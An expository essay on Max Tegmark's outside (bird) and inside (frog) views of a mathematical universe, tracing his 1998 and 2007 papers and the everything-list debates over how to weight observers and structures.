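# Tegmark's frog's-eye and bird's-eye views of a mathematical multiverse

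## The 1998 paper: one structure seen from outside and from inside

The bird perspective and the frog perspective are two ways of viewing a world that mathematics describes completely. The bird perspective, or outside view, is that of a mathematician who studies the whole description. The frog perspective, or inside view, is how the same world appears to an observer living in it.

The terms come from the physicist Max Tegmark, who proposed in *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?* that every structure that exists in mathematics also exists physically, and that people are parts of one such structure. He needed both views to test the proposal, because a physicist who writes down a structure has only the bird's description, while every observation is made by a frog inside the structure. In the plainest version of the image, from his later essay *Many lives in many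 worlds* (2007), the physicist looks over the equations as a bird looks over a landscape, and the observer is a frog on the ground below. It is harder than it sounds to determine whether the bird's description, if complete, also fixes what the frog should expect to see.

The paper has three dates. In its sequel, *The Mathematical Universe*, Tegmark (2007) says that he wrote it in 1996. He gave the same year when he announced the sequel to the everything-list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist, under the title *A sequel to my 1996 "ultimate ensemble theory" paper*. The preprint appeared in April 1997, and the journal *Annals of Physics* printed the paper in 1998.

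### Structures and the observers in them

A mathematical structure is a set of abstract entities with relations between them and no other properties. Tegmark illustrates this with a very small one, the group with two elements, which a mathematician can write in at least two notations:

| As addition | As multiplication |
|---|---|
| 0 + 0 = 0 | e × e = e |
| 0 + 1 = 1 | e × a = a |
| 1 + 0 = 1 | a × e = a |
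| 1 + 1 = 0 | a × a = e |

Replacing 0 with e, 1 with a and + with × turns the left column into the right. The words "even" and "odd" would also work, since even plus odd is odd, odd plus odd is even, and so on. All these versions describe the same structure with different labels. The entity called 0 has no properties beyond its role in the four relations.

In the 1998 paper, Tegmark reaches the same idea through formal systems, which are collections of symbols with rules for which strings are well formed and which are theorems. Systems that differ only in notation, or in which equivalent set of axioms they start from, belong to one class, which he calls the structure.

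Tegmark postulates that physical existence is equivalent to mathematical existence. Following the mathematician David Hilbert, he counts a structure as existing mathematically if it is free from contradiction. He says a structure exists physically if any observers in it would perceive themselves as living in a physically real world. This operational definition makes the postulate less extravagant than it sounds. Tegmark notes that one could drop the phrase "physical existence" and say only that observers in any structure will find their world real. He thinks it makes no difference whether worlds without observers exist physically. The drawback of this definition is that the theory's whole content then concerns what frogs, the observers inside a structure, perceive.

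Tegmark supposes that most physicists hold either that the world is not wholly mathematical or that only some mathematical structures exist physically. He asks those who hold the second view what singles out the structures that exist. A proton has about 1836 times the mass of an electron, but a structure with a ratio of 1996 would be equally valid mathematically. He allows that a theory with one privileged structure might turn out to be correct, though perhaps disappointing. He presses harder on testability, arguing that the claim that some other structure does not exist physically has no observable consequences.

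Tegmark calls an observer, regarded as part of a structure, a self-aware substructure, or SAS. He defines the term loosely to avoid assuming that observers resemble humans. A SAS is capable of some form of logical thought, and it counts as self-aware if it thinks that it is. Since thinking means having one thought after another, it must perceive some kind of time, but it need not perceive space, have a metabolism, or reproduce. He concludes that any structure containing a SAS must have enough complexity, enough predictability for the SAS to make inferences about its future perceptions, and enough stability for it to last while it makes them. He uses these conditions to argue that more than three dimensions of space would rule out stable atoms, and that with more or fewer than one dimension of time the equations would not let an observer predict anything. He offers these as plausibility arguments,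 not proofs.

The definition appears circular, since it explains self-awareness by what a thing thinks about itself. But it serves Tegmark's purpose, which is to turn "what would an observer see?" into a question about mathematics. If the observer is only a part of the structure, then in principle the structure contains the answer.

### From planets to wave functions

Tegmark then takes physical theories roughly in the order of their discovery and asks what bird and frog each have in front of them.

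In the classical mechanics of the solar system, the bird sees a list of functions **r**ᵢ(t), one for each body, which give three numbers for every value of t and obey coupled differential equations. The frog sees planets and stars moving in three-dimensional space. The two descriptions match almost term for term, with **r** corresponding to position and t to time, and Tegmark remarks that the distinction between them is easy to overlook.

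The distinction between the two views starts to matter in special relativity. For electricity and magnetism, the bird sees fields and currents defined on a four-dimensional space and related by Maxwell's equations. Nothing moves in this four-dimensional world, but the frog perceives it as a three-dimensional world that keeps changing. What the frog perceives depends on how fast it is moving as well as where it is. Tegmark points out that Hendrik Lorentz and others had already written down most of the correct equations, and that Albert Einstein added an account of how they relate to what observers perceive.

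Much the same thing happened again with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, whose mathematics Hermann Minkowski and Bernhard Riemann had largely supplied. Tegmark imagines a genie granting Isaac Newton a last wish on the eve of his death. Newton asks for the best equations of gravity from 300 years in the future. The genie writes out Einstein's field equations and the equation for the paths of falling bodies, and explains all the notation. Tegmark leaves open whether Newton would recognise this as a generalisation of his own theory, but implies that Newton would have the complete outside view and might still have no idea what it would be like to live in the world the equations describe.

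The story illustrates how difficult the translation is, but Tegmark thinks Newton could do it in principle, given enough time and cleverness. He considers the rules that connect equations to observations redundant, because one could in principle calculate a perception from its "location", his word for the combination of a structure, an observer in it and a moment of that observer's time.

Quantum mechanics has the widest gap. The bird has a wave function, a mathematical object that evolves deterministically in an abstract space called Hilbert space. The frog has a world in which things happen seemingly at random, with probabilities that physicists compute from the wave function very accurately. How can a process without chance look like chance from within? The answer Tegmark accepts is that of the physicist Hugh Everett, who in 1957 proposed that the wave function never does anything except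 evolve by its ordinary equation. Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, works through a simple case. An atom is in an equal superposition of two states, spin up and spin down, and an observer measures it. The equation turns this into a sum of two terms:

(|↑⟩ + |↓⟩)/√2 ⊗ |ready⟩ → (|↑⟩ ⊗ |saw up⟩ + |↓⟩ ⊗ |saw down⟩)/√2

Both terms remain, and each contains an observer who remembers a single definite result. After n such measurements there are 2ⁿ terms of equal weight, and in a typical one the observer's record looks like a series of coin tosses. Nearly every frog therefore sees random results, even though the bird sees nothing random.

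This account has two gaps. First, Everett did not explain why nobody perceives the superposition itself, for instance a pencil lying in two places on a table. The explanation came more than a decade later with decoherence, in which contact with the surroundings (a single air molecule is enough) keeps the terms from affecting one another in any way the observers could notice. Second, counting terms gives the right probabilities here only because the terms have equal weight. For unequal weights, Tegmark refers the reader to Everett.

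The gap between the two views widens because, with each theory, fewer of the frog's familiar notions have a direct counterpart in the equations. Planetary theory gives everything a position and a time. Relativity removes the passing of time, and in general relativity the coordinates also lose their meaning, since an observer can perceive only what does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Quantum mechanics, on Everett's reading, removes the assumption that one observer now corresponds to exactly one observer later.

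Tegmark expects the trend to continue. A quantum theory of gravity has to contain all these theories as special cases, so its inside view should be even harder to work out. He imagines the genie returning to write the final equations on a blackboard the night before a conference, where perhaps nobody recognises them in the morning. This extrapolates from a handful of cases, and the largest step depends on accepting Everett's interpretation, which physicists have not agreed to do. When Tegmark polled a quantum mechanics workshop in August 1997, 13 people voted for the older Copenhagen interpretation, 8 for Everett's "many worlds" and 18 for none of the options or undecided. He called the poll highly unscientific but thought it showed a striking shift away from Copenhagen. Gibney (2025), in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, reports a survey by *Nature* with more than 1,100 responses.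 In that survey, 36% favoured Copenhagen and 15% many worlds, and only 24% of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct.

### Perceiving what is useful

To explain why ordinary experience is so unlike the outside view, Tegmark suggests that observers perceive only the aspects of the structure, and of themselves, that are useful to perceive, namely the fairly stable and predictable ones. He gives a Darwinian argument that humans are self-aware because parts of their world are predictable and thinking about those parts helps them to reproduce. He compares the brain with the immune system, which is also a very complex defence against enemies but does not seem to be self-aware, presumably because sophisticated thought is of little use against such small enemies over the longer times involved.

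Tegmark draws three consequences for how observers see themselves. First, they see themselves as local. In general relativity, a person is a line through four-dimensional spacetime, but she perceives herself as a point in a three-dimensional world where things happen. In quantum mechanics, a person whose state spreads over two cities becomes two observers, each of whom feels that she is in only one. Second, observers see themselves as unique, although in the bird's view of quantum mechanics an observer can branch into several versions, entangled with everything around them. From inside, an observer perceives this branching as slight randomness, which physicists model by averaging over everything outside her, as though she were an isolated system. Third, observers see themselves as permanent, although a person replaces most of her cells and memories several times in her life. They perceive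 objects in the same way. In an example Tegmark borrows from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, people watching the sea perceive traveling waves because the waves last, although the water only bobs up and down.

The argument is stronger for some of these than for others. In the quantum case, decoherence supplies much of the explanation by showing which states are stable enough for any creature to track. Evolution then only has to favour creatures that track them. Usefulness adds little to the explanation of why time seems to pass, because Tegmark's definition of a SAS already includes subjective time, so that an observer extended along a static line perceives one moment after another.

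Tegmark raises a further difficulty in a footnote. If all structures exist, some observers presumably exist without any evolutionary past, and nothing guarantees that they perceive what is useful. He replies that processes that multiply observers will dramatically affect the probabilities, so the vast majority of observers should have evolved. That may well be right, but it relies on a way of counting observers across structures.

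### Why Copenhagen has no bird

The Copenhagen interpretation, which grew out of the work of Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, separates the observer and the classical world of instruments from the quantum system under study. It holds that a particle has definite properties only when someone measures it, and that its wave function then "collapses" to a single result. Tegmark objects that no mathematical structure corresponds to this interpretation. He argues that it treats the frog's classical world as real from the start and denies that a bird's view exists.

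This is because no equation in the theory specifies when a collapse occurs, so the theory needs a postulate about measurement in ordinary language. The word "measurement" belongs to the frog's view, whereas a mathematical structure has only entities and relations. If "measurement" cannot be derived from the equations, then the equations do not describe the whole world, and the bird has no complete structure to look at.

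In his paper on interpretations, Tegmark turns this into a choice between two paradigms. In the one he calls Platonic, the outside view is real, and an infinitely intelligent mathematician with the equations of the universe could work out which observers it contains, what they perceive and even what language they would invent. In the other, the inside view is real and the mathematics is a useful approximation to it. He calls both tenable, though he plainly prefers the first. His charge that Copenhagen lacks an outside view therefore classifies the interpretation, and someone who starts from experience can accept that description. The physicist Anton Zeilinger comes close to accepting it. Gibney quotes him as saying at a centenary meeting in 2025 that "there is no quantum world", by which he meant that quantum states describe information and exist only in his head. But Copenhagen's supporters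 disagree about the wave function. In the *Nature* survey, 63% of them took it to be information about probabilities, while 29% took it to represent something real, and the views of that second group are hard to reconcile with Tegmark's account of Copenhagen.

### The four levels

Readers often meet the 1998 postulate under the name "Level IV multiverse". The numbering is later. Tegmark (2003), in *Parallel Universes*, sorted the parallel worlds that physicists had proposed into four levels:

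- Level I consists of regions of an infinite space too far away for us to observe, with the same laws of physics as ours but different initial conditions.
- Level II consists of other "bubbles" in which inflation, a rapid stretching of space, has come to an end, with the same fundamental equations but perhaps different constants, particles and numbers of dimensions.
- Level III consists of the other branches of the quantum wave function, which add no new kinds of world to the first two levels.
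- Level IV consists of all other mathematical structures, with different fundamental equations.

The first three levels all lie within a single structure, so the distinction between bird and frog does not depend on believing in the fourth. The frog's difficulty in predicting its own future begins at Level I. Tegmark estimates that if space is infinite and matter fills it evenly enough, an exact copy of any given reader exists roughly 10^(10^29) metres away, with the same memories up to this moment. Even someone who knew the entire state of the cosmos could not compute her own future, because she could not tell which copy she was. Tegmark says the best she could do is predict probabilities.

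## From the outside view to a prediction: the debate over weights, 1998 to 2007

An observer who cannot tell which copy of herself she is needs a way to turn what she has perceived so far into probabilities. In his 1998 paper, Tegmark gave a rule for this that depends on the weight given to each possible location. He dealt with the weights in a few words, and members of the everything-list argued about them for the next ten years.

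### The 1998 rule

Tegmark writes a location as L = (i, j, t), for the structure, the observer and the moment. Suppose an observer has perceived Y up to now and wants to know the probability of perceiving X after a further interval Δt. In the simplest case, Tegmark's rule is

P(X|Y) ∝ Σ P(X|i, j, t+Δt) P(Y|i, j, t)

The sum runs over all locations. The factor P(Y|i, j, t) is 1 if the observer at that location perceives Y and 0 if she does not, since a location determines a perception. The factor P(X|i, j, t+Δt) does the same for X and the same observer a little later. The product is therefore 1 wherever X follows Y, and 0 everywhere else. The sign ∝ means that one still has to divide the sum by its total over all possible values of X, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The result is, in effect, the number of cases in which Y leads to X divided by the number in which Y leads to anything.

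Each case counts once because Tegmark assumes a "uniform prior", meaning that the observer treats all locations as equally probable before taking Y into account. He regards the procedure as an extension of ordinary practice. A physicist who predicts the period of a pendulum already allows for errors in its length and in the local strength of gravity. Tegmark interprets the error in gravity as uncertainty about where the observer is in spacetime, and quantum uncertainty as uncertainty about which branch the observer is in. His theory adds uncertainty about which mathematical structure the observer is in, so the physicist would also have to average over different formulas for the period.

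The simple rule does not allow for the branching of observers in Everett's quantum mechanics, so the general rule has an extra factor:

P(X|Y) ∝ Σ P(X|i, j₁, t+Δt) P(j₁|i, j₀) P(Y|i, j₀, t)

Here j₀ is the observer now, j₁ is one of her successors, and P(j₁|i, j₀) is the probability of going from j₀ to j₁. Even an observer who knew her present location exactly could not be certain of her next perception. This probability also needs a value, and counting successors gives the wrong one when the branches have unequal weights.

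### One description, four predictions

Tegmark derives the rule by giving equal weight to locations, but in the paper's conclusions he describes it as a sum "giving equal weight to all mathematical structures" consistent with X and Y. These are different rules, and their results can differ widely.

Suppose there are only two structures, A and B. In A, three observers perceive Y. Two of them go on to perceive X, and the third perceives X′ instead. In B, only one observer perceives Y, and she goes on to perceive X′. A full description of A takes 5 bits, and one of B takes 3. If a structure with an n-bit description has weight 2⁻ⁿ, then A has weight 1/32 and B has weight 1/8.

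| Weighting | Each Y-location in A | The Y-location in B | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| All locations equal | 1 | 1 | 2/4 = 1/2 |
| Structures equal, locations share | 1/3 | 1 | (2/3)/2 = 1/3 |
| 2⁻ⁿ, each location gets its structure's full weight | 1/32 | 1/8 | 2/7 |
| 2⁻ⁿ, locations share | 1/96 | 1/8 | 2/15 |

The probability of X falls from 50% to about 13%, although a mathematician studying A and B from outside would describe the same two structures every time. That description specifies which perceptions occur and which of them follow Y, but it does not determine what the observer should expect unless one can also derive the weights from the structures.

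### Why the weights cannot all be equal

Structures cannot all have equal weight if there are infinitely many of them, even though equal weights look like the least arbitrary choice. If each structure had the same positive probability p, any collection of more than 1/p structures would have a total probability above 1, which is impossible. If p were one in a million, for example, a million and one structures would be too many. If p were zero, the probabilities of an infinite list of structures would add up to zero instead of 1. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber raised this objection in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), against Tegmark's remark that all structures have equal statistical weight at the outset. He concluded that the weights have to depend on complexity.

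Tegmark's paper offers a partial defence. The rule needs only ratios, so one could give every structure a weight of 1 and divide by the number that fit Y, as long as that number is finite. Tegmark suggested that the structures which contain observers, and which those observers could tell apart, might be few enough to catalogue. If infinitely many cases fit, however, the answer depends on the order of counting. Alternating X and X′ cases gives 1/2, while taking two X cases for every X′ case from the same infinite sets gives 2/3. Locations within a single structure raise the same problem, because an infinite space can contain infinitely many copies of an observer.

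Tegmark had nearly given up his theory over a calculation of this kind. He explains in a footnote that he once thought the three dimensions of space ruled it out. If every higher number of dimensions suited observers at least as well, the probability of living in only three would be practically zero. He kept the theory because atoms are not stable in more than three dimensions. With weights that favour simple structures, a low number might not have been surprising.

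### The everything-list and the weight 2⁻ⁿ

The computer engineer Wei Dai (1998) founded the everything-list on 15 January 1998. One of his suggested topics was how to choose a reasonable probability distribution over the universes one might be in. He offered three papers as a basis for discussion: Tegmark's, an earlier one by Schmidhuber on computing all universes, and one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the Doomsday argument, an attempt to infer how many people will ever live from one's own place in the order of births. Members therefore had to think from the start about how to weight both universes and observers.

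Russell Standish (1999), in *White Rabbits, Measure and Max*, took up Dai's question about universes. He supposed that only infinite strings of 0s and 1s exist. A description of a world fixes the first n bits of a string and leaves the later bits free. If the measure on the strings is uniform, half of them begin with 1, a quarter with 10 and an eighth with 101. Each additional fixed bit halves the share, so a description of n bits has measure 2⁻ⁿ. The collection of all strings, in which no bit is fixed, has measure 1 and contains no information.

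This avoids the obstacle to equal weights. The uniform measure gives every individual string the same measure, zero, but a world corresponds to a set of strings, which can have positive measure. Standish concluded that observers should expect simple physical laws and a long evolution leading up to themselves. His derivation assumes a particular way of encoding worlds as strings, and another language could change n. The complexity weighting Tegmark considered in 2007 also depends on notation.

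The choice of weights could even affect what experimenters should expect to observe. Schmidhuber used Bayes' theorem to show that, among the universes that contain you, the probability of being in a particular one is proportional to its prior weight. He then compared weights based on the length of a universe's shortest program with weights that also penalise long computing times. Under the second kind, which he favoured, apparently random events such as the decay of a neutron should follow a hidden pattern that a short and fast program could generate. This prediction conflicts with the usual view that such decays are truly random. Schmidhuber suggested that the pattern had not been found because nobody had looked for it systematically.

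### Any moment, or only the next one?

Members of the list also disagreed about how to weigh observer-moments, the brief segments of an observer's experience. Under the absolute self-sampling assumption (ASSA), an observer should reason as if her present moment were drawn at random from all observer-moments. Under the relative version (RSSA), she should reason as if her next moment were drawn only from those that continue her present one.

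The difference matters most when an observer may die. In Everett's picture, she nearly always survives in some branch, however small its weight. If she considers only moments that continue her present one, she will always expect to be in such a branch. This conclusion is known as quantum immortality.

Jacques Mallah, then a graduate student, accepted many worlds but argued in *Re: Recent paper on MWI* (1999) that they give an observer no better chance of reaching old age than a single infinite universe does. Some people will live to an extreme age in either case, and the fraction who do is the same. He held that the "effective probability" of an experience is proportional to its measure, and that nearly all the measure belongs to ordinary lifetimes. He added that if many worlds did make the average observer immortal, our ages would be evidence against the theory, because they do not seem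 to be a random draw from immortal lives.

Standish replied that age is the wrong thing to test this way. In Standish (2000), *Re: PhD-thesis on Observational Selection Effects*, he quoted Mallah's description of "two long-opposed camps, the ASSA (correct) and RSSA (idiotic)" and argued that the two assumptions apply to different questions. An observer who already knows her age has no reason to think she might be experiencing a moment from another age. Standish's version of the ASSA was also narrower than Mallah's, since it sampled only from the moments of one individual's life.

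In the 2007 discussion of Dai's *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, Stathis Papaioannou hoped to reconcile the two assumptions by imagining that everyone lives for exactly 120 years and one minute. Someone who had forgotten her age would be foolish to guess that she was over 120, because only about one in 63 million minutes of her life comes after that age. Yet she would be certain to reach that minute eventually. Standish objected that under the ASSA each experience is a fresh draw, so nothing guarantees that she will ever experience the last minute. The example shows that a person can be certain to reach a moment even if it makes up a tiny share of her life, but it assumes that her life doesn't branch, an assumption that quantum immortality puts in doubt.

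Youness Ayaita suggested in 2007 that no fundamental measure was necessary. When someone asks what she will experience next, the relevant moments are those in which she remembers asking, and the probabilities of quantum theory are usually appropriate for them. Someone who wakes with no memory and asks who she is must consider a much wider class of moments. This explains why both assumptions can seem obvious, but answering either question still requires weights.

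Mallah wanted the widest class of observers. *RE: PhD-thesis on Observational Selection Effects* (Mallah, 2000) discusses a case of Bostrom's in which Adam, the first man, resolves to have children unless a wounded deer turns up. If he has children, billions of people will follow, and Adam will be an extraordinarily early observer. If he reasons as a random draw from all observers, he should therefore expect the deer. Bostrom thought this crazy. Mallah accepted this odd conclusion, but only for a single attempt in a world that Adam knew to contain no other observers. With many worlds, he argued, there are Adams on both kinds of branch, and the probability of a deer stays at its ordinary value. Adam might still suspect a special law of nature linking deer to his plans, but Mallah would multiply the probability of such a law by 2⁻ˡ, where l is the number of extra bits needed to specify it.

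### Levy's spark

George Levy (2001), in *First, Third Person and Continuum*, illustrated the problem with a simple numerical example. He adapted a thought experiment of Tegmark's in which a quantum event decides whether a device kills the experimenter. In Levy's version, a quantum coin lands heads or tails with equal probability. If it lands heads, nothing happens. If it lands tails, a circuit produces a visible spark meant to set off an explosive, but the explosive may be wet and goes off only half the time. The explosion follows the spark too quickly for the experimenter to notice the spark first.

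| Outcome | Outside witness | Experimenter |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Tails, spark, no detonation | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Tails, spark, detonation | 0.25 | 0 |

The experimenter survives the first two outcomes, which have a total probability of 0.75. Given survival, the chance of seeing a spark without a detonation is 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33. If p₁ is the chance of a spark and p₂ the chance that the explosive responds, the general formula is p₁(1 − p₂) / [(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₂)]. Levy writes 1 − p₁ for the chance of tails where he means p₁, which makes no difference with a fair coin. He took the example to show that the list's first-person and third-person views are the ends of a continuum.

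Tegmark's 1998 rule also gives 0.33 if a dead observer has no perception, because it divides only by the total for possible perceptions. The two figures conflict less than they seem to. The next day, Levy (2001), *Re: First, Third Person and Continuum*, explained that his result was the probability of observing the spark given that one is alive. An outside witness who learned that the experimenter had survived would also arrive at 0.33. The disagreement is about whether the experimenter may assume before the coin lands that she will survive. The RSSA allows this because she has no next moment to draw if she dies.

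Levy expected Mallah to object to the division by 0.75. Mallah's reason appears in his reply to Dai's *no need for anthropic reasoning* (2001), where he held that any reasonable goal depends on the total measure of conscious thoughts before it is rescaled to 1. In Levy's case, the living experimenter's measure falls to 0.75 of its original value after one round and to about 0.056 after ten. A third of the survivors of any one round would still have seen a spark in that round. Mallah can accept that fraction without taking comfort from it, because he regards the lost measure as a loss of life like any other.

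### Dai's proposal and his retreat

Dai had proposed a way to weigh universes and observers together, which Hal Finney (2005) stated clearly in *UD + ASSA*. The "UD" is the universal distribution. It weights each pattern by the probability that a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, outputs that pattern when given a random program. Short programs are more likely to come up by chance than long ones, so the distribution again favours simplicity. Dai treated an observer-moment as such a pattern. Under the ASSA, the weight of an observer-moment is then the probability of having that experience.

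Finney expected most of the weight of observers like us to come from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that picks out an observer in it. The bird's description and an address together thus give the frog's probability. In the invented example, if the address of one location among A's three takes log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6, each location has a weight of 1/96 and the probability of X is 2/15. Paul Christiano, who reached the same idea independently in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011), pointed out that even in an infinite space one can still ask how much of you there is, because remote copies have long addresses and so add little. An odd drawback, noted on the wiki page *UDASSA*, is that someone easier to locate has more measure, twice as much for every bit saved in the address, though nothing in her experience is different.

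Dai already had doubts by the time Finney wrote. In the 2001 message he proposed that someone betting on a coin doesn't need to ask what the probability of heads is. She can consider all the instances of herself, in every world, and choose the answer that would have the best consequences if they all gave it. Mallah answered that she would still need to know the measure of each result, and that finding something out is a different task from deciding what to do. Dai replied that beliefs that don't affect action might as well be anything.

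Dai sharpened the argument in September 2007 with a thought experiment. A mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer you cannot escape. He throws a fair ten-sided die and will support your family if you guess correctly whether it landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 extra copies of you before you answer. The copies run identically, so they all give the same answer. Of the 100 instances of you across ten equally likely universes, 91 are in the one where the die shows 0, so by the ASSA you should assign 0 a probability of 0.91. Yet Dai would answer "no", because that supports his family in nine universes instead of one.

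Finney agreed with the answer but not with the conclusion. He argued that if the copies were allowed to diverge, it would be compelling to think you were in the larger group, yet you would still answer "no". The probability could therefore be right even though it doesn't affect the choice. Papaioannou observed that the result depends on the family not being copied. If the prize were instead a pleasure for each copy that guessed correctly, "yes" would reward 91 copies and "no" only nine. Under Dai's 2019 repost, *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, a reader questioned the figure of 0.91, arguing that a program needs an extra log₂ 90 bits to specify which copy is meant. The extra bits would cancel the effect of the copying if the program first locates the group and then a copy within it. If it can locate each copy directly, as easily as it could a single one, the copies' weights add up as Dai assumed.

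Dai answered Finney by asking why we should bother with the ASSA's probability if we end up ignoring it. This is a more modest objection than saying the probability is false, which the example does not prove. The measure of one's own moments and the measure of the outcomes one can affect normally rise and fall together. When someone is copied, the two measures no longer do, and Dai thought that only the outcomes should then count.

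He also objected to the universal distribution. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (2007), Dai wrote that there are infinitely many universal Turing machines, each with its own distribution, and that he could not imagine what would justify choosing one. Another problem is that the distribution gives no weight to structures that no program can compute, although computation is a small part of mathematics. Finney had agreed that this was a serious problem in *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005), where he discussed Dai's example of a device that solves the halting problem, meaning it can determine whether any given program will ever stop. If someone gives such a device a probability of zero, no amount of evidence can convince them that it exists. Dai tried basing weights on descriptions in set theory instead, but he then had to choose a set theory, and some possible structures might not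 be sets at all.

Dai concluded that there need not be an objective measure. If nobody is drawing a moment at random, the measure has nothing to describe, and the weights can express how much a person cares about what happens in each world. Dai admitted that this reasoning looks alien and that he was not sure anyone could practise it. It also fits badly with Tegmark's claim that his theory is testable, which relied on the theory giving probabilities for observations. If physicists may weight the structures by what they care about, the same measurement can count against the theory for one physicist but not for another.

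## The 2007 paper: deriving the inside view from the outside view

In 1998 Tegmark postulated that mathematical existence and physical existence are the same. In *The Mathematical Universe*, which he sent to colleagues in April 2007, he tried to replace the postulate with an argument, and then asked how anyone could derive the frog's view from the bird's.

### From an independent reality to a mathematical one

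Tegmark's argument starts from the assumption, which he expects most physicists to share, that there is an external reality completely independent of humans. A complete description of it would then have to make sense to aliens or supercomputers that lack human concepts such as "particle" and "observation", which he calls "baggage". Present theories combine equations with baggage, the words that connect the equations to what people observe. His extreme example is the Norse myth of a giant tree that supports the Earth, which is all baggage because it defines neither "tree" nor "Earth".

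A description without baggage contains only meaningless labels and the relations between the labelled things. "God created Adam and Eve" becomes the statement that one element of a set of three stands in a certain relation to the other two, with no connotation of omnipotence. A complete description of this kind is therefore a mathematical structure. Two structures are the same if their elements can be matched one to one in a way that preserves all the relations. Tegmark concludes that a reality which matches a structure in this way is that structure. This is the Mathematical Universe Hypothesis (MUH).

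In *Our Mathematical Universe?*, a review of the book in which Tegmark repeated the argument, the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield (2014) accepts everything except the last step. He agrees that reality is independent of us and must have an objective description. But he distinguishes two meanings of "is". In "a is b" it can mean that a and b are the same thing, while in "Max is tall" it gives Max one property among many. Butterfield's family has the property of having more than two members, but it also has masses and temperatures. Similarly, an objective description may show that the world instantiates a mathematical structure without showing that the world is only a mathematical structure.

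Tegmark's 2007 reply to this was that any leftover properties would have no observable effects. Butterfield answers with an example from electromagnetism, in which two particles with charges of +3 and −2 units have their charges changed to −3 and +2. The laws treat both arrangements alike, so all the relations between the quantities carry over. Yet he holds that they are different states of affairs, in which case charge has a nature beyond its relations. He concedes that the example is not conclusive, because someone who believes only in relations can say that the change was merely one of labels, like writing e for 0 in the two-element group. But that belief is an extra premise, and Tegmark claimed to need only the independence of reality. Butterfield is right that the MUH doesn't follow from that independence alone.

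However, no observer could tell whether the world is a mathematical structure or only instantiates one. In either case, a physicist who has the equations must still work out what observers in that world would see.

### Strands of spaghetti

Time is one of the difficulties, since a mathematical structure never changes. Tegmark writes that if history were a film, the structure would be the entire tape, not a single frame. He imagines a world of particles that obey Newton's laws. In four-dimensional spacetime the history of each particle is a line, and the lines together resemble a tangle of spaghetti. A particle that the frog sees moving at constant velocity is, to the bird, a straight, uncooked strand. Two particles that orbit each other are a pair of strands wound into a double helix, and the bird describes as a shape what the frog explains by gravity.

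The frog is also a thick bundle of pasta strands, tangled in a complicated way that stores and processes information. In Tegmark's account, this processing produces self-awareness at each position along the bundle, and the frog perceives the series as time passing. A cross-section of the bundle can contain records of other cross-sections, which helps explain why a frog at any one position believes it has a past.

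The same view of time changes what it would mean to simulate a universe. Tegmark argues that a computer could store the whole four-dimensional history instead of calculating one moment after another as time passes for the inhabitants, and that this history should feel just as real from inside. Since simple equations and a simple initial state might be enough to specify everything, the description could probably fit on a memory stick. He finds it absurd that the stick's existence could affect whether the world it describes is real.

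### Physics from scratch

Suppose physicists, like Newton in the story of the genie, were given the complete equations of the world with no hint of how to interpret them. Tegmark thinks the question of what they should do next is one of the most important in theoretical physics, because without an answer nobody could test a theory of everything against observation.

Tegmark makes the task easier by introducing a view between the frog's and the bird's, which he calls the consensus view. From the frog's perspective, the world turns upside down when the frog stands on its head and disappears when it closes its eyes. People correct for such things without thinking about it and arrive at a shared account of the world. A cat, a bee that sees polarised light and a bat that uses sonar have very different experiences, but they all agree on whether a door is open. He argues that fundamental physics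 has to derive only this consensus view from the equations, and can leave the step from there to an individual's experience to the study of consciousness. This is a more modest aim than in 1998, when his rule for probabilities applied directly to perceptions.

Tegmark begins with the structure's symmetries, or automorphisms. An automorphism rearranges the elements of a structure while preserving every relation between them. His main example is three-dimensional Euclidean space, whose points are vectors **r** that one can add, multiply by numbers and combine in a dot product, which determines lengths and angles. A rotation R preserves all these relations. For the dot product,

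(R**r**₁) · (R**r**₂) = **r**₁ · **r**₂

A quarter turn about the vertical axis, for instance, takes (1, 2, 0) to (−2, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 0) to (−1, 3, 0). Their dot product is 5 before and after the turn. Because the points have no properties except their relations, an observer in this space could not distinguish it from a rotated version.

The same analysis shows that this cannot be the space we live in. It has a special point, the origin, and no rotation takes a point near the origin to one further away. An observer could therefore detect the centre of the universe. Tegmark removes the surplus relations in two stages:

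| Relations in the structure | Changes that preserve them | What an observer could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Sums, multiples and dot products of vectors | Rotations and reflections | Distance from a central point |
| Distances between points, as pure numbers | The same, and shifts | A natural unit of length, but no centre |
| Angles and ratios of distances | The same, and changes of scale | Shapes, but no absolute size |

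A mathematician who had never experienced space could find four kinds of symmetry in the last structure, which people already call shifts, rotations, reflections and changes of scale. The physicist Eugene Wigner and others got much further by a similar method. They used the symmetries of spacetime in special relativity to derive which masses and spins a quantum object could have. But they assumed quantum mechanics, and Tegmark leaves open how far their results extend to other structures.

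Tegmark says he has no complete answer. Symmetries show what an observer cannot distinguish, but they do not show which parts of a structure are observers or what those observers perceive. For angles, durations and probabilities, he starts from the experience that people measure them, then looks for the corresponding quantities in the equations. Einstein used this approach with great success, but it relies on the frog's view as a guide, so it does not derive that view from the structure alone.

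### Randomness and Borel's theorem

Whether or not this work is finished, the MUH implies that nothing happens by chance, because the relations in a structure are fixed. A complete description also cannot leave the universe's initial state unspecified. Anything that looks random to the frog must look that way because the frog does not know where in the structure it is.

Tegmark's example is an observer who uses quantum measurements to generate a string of random bits. On Everett's account, every possible string occurs in some branch. An infinite string gives the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, so the observers in all the branches correspond to all such numbers. The mathematician Émile Borel proved in 1909 that almost all of these numbers are "normal". In a normal number, half the binary digits are ones, each of the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 appears a quarter of the time, and so on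 for longer patterns. Almost every observer therefore finds the statistics of a fair coin. Much the same is true of finite strings. More than 99.8% of all 1,000-bit strings contain between 450 and 550 ones.

"Almost all" means the exceptions have a total length of zero on the line from 0 to 1. But length is a measure, and using it here means assuming that equal lengths have equal probabilities. Like counting branches, this works only if the outcomes are equally likely. For the general quantum rule, Tegmark relies on work by the physicist David Deutsch and says the rule has "arguably" been derived.

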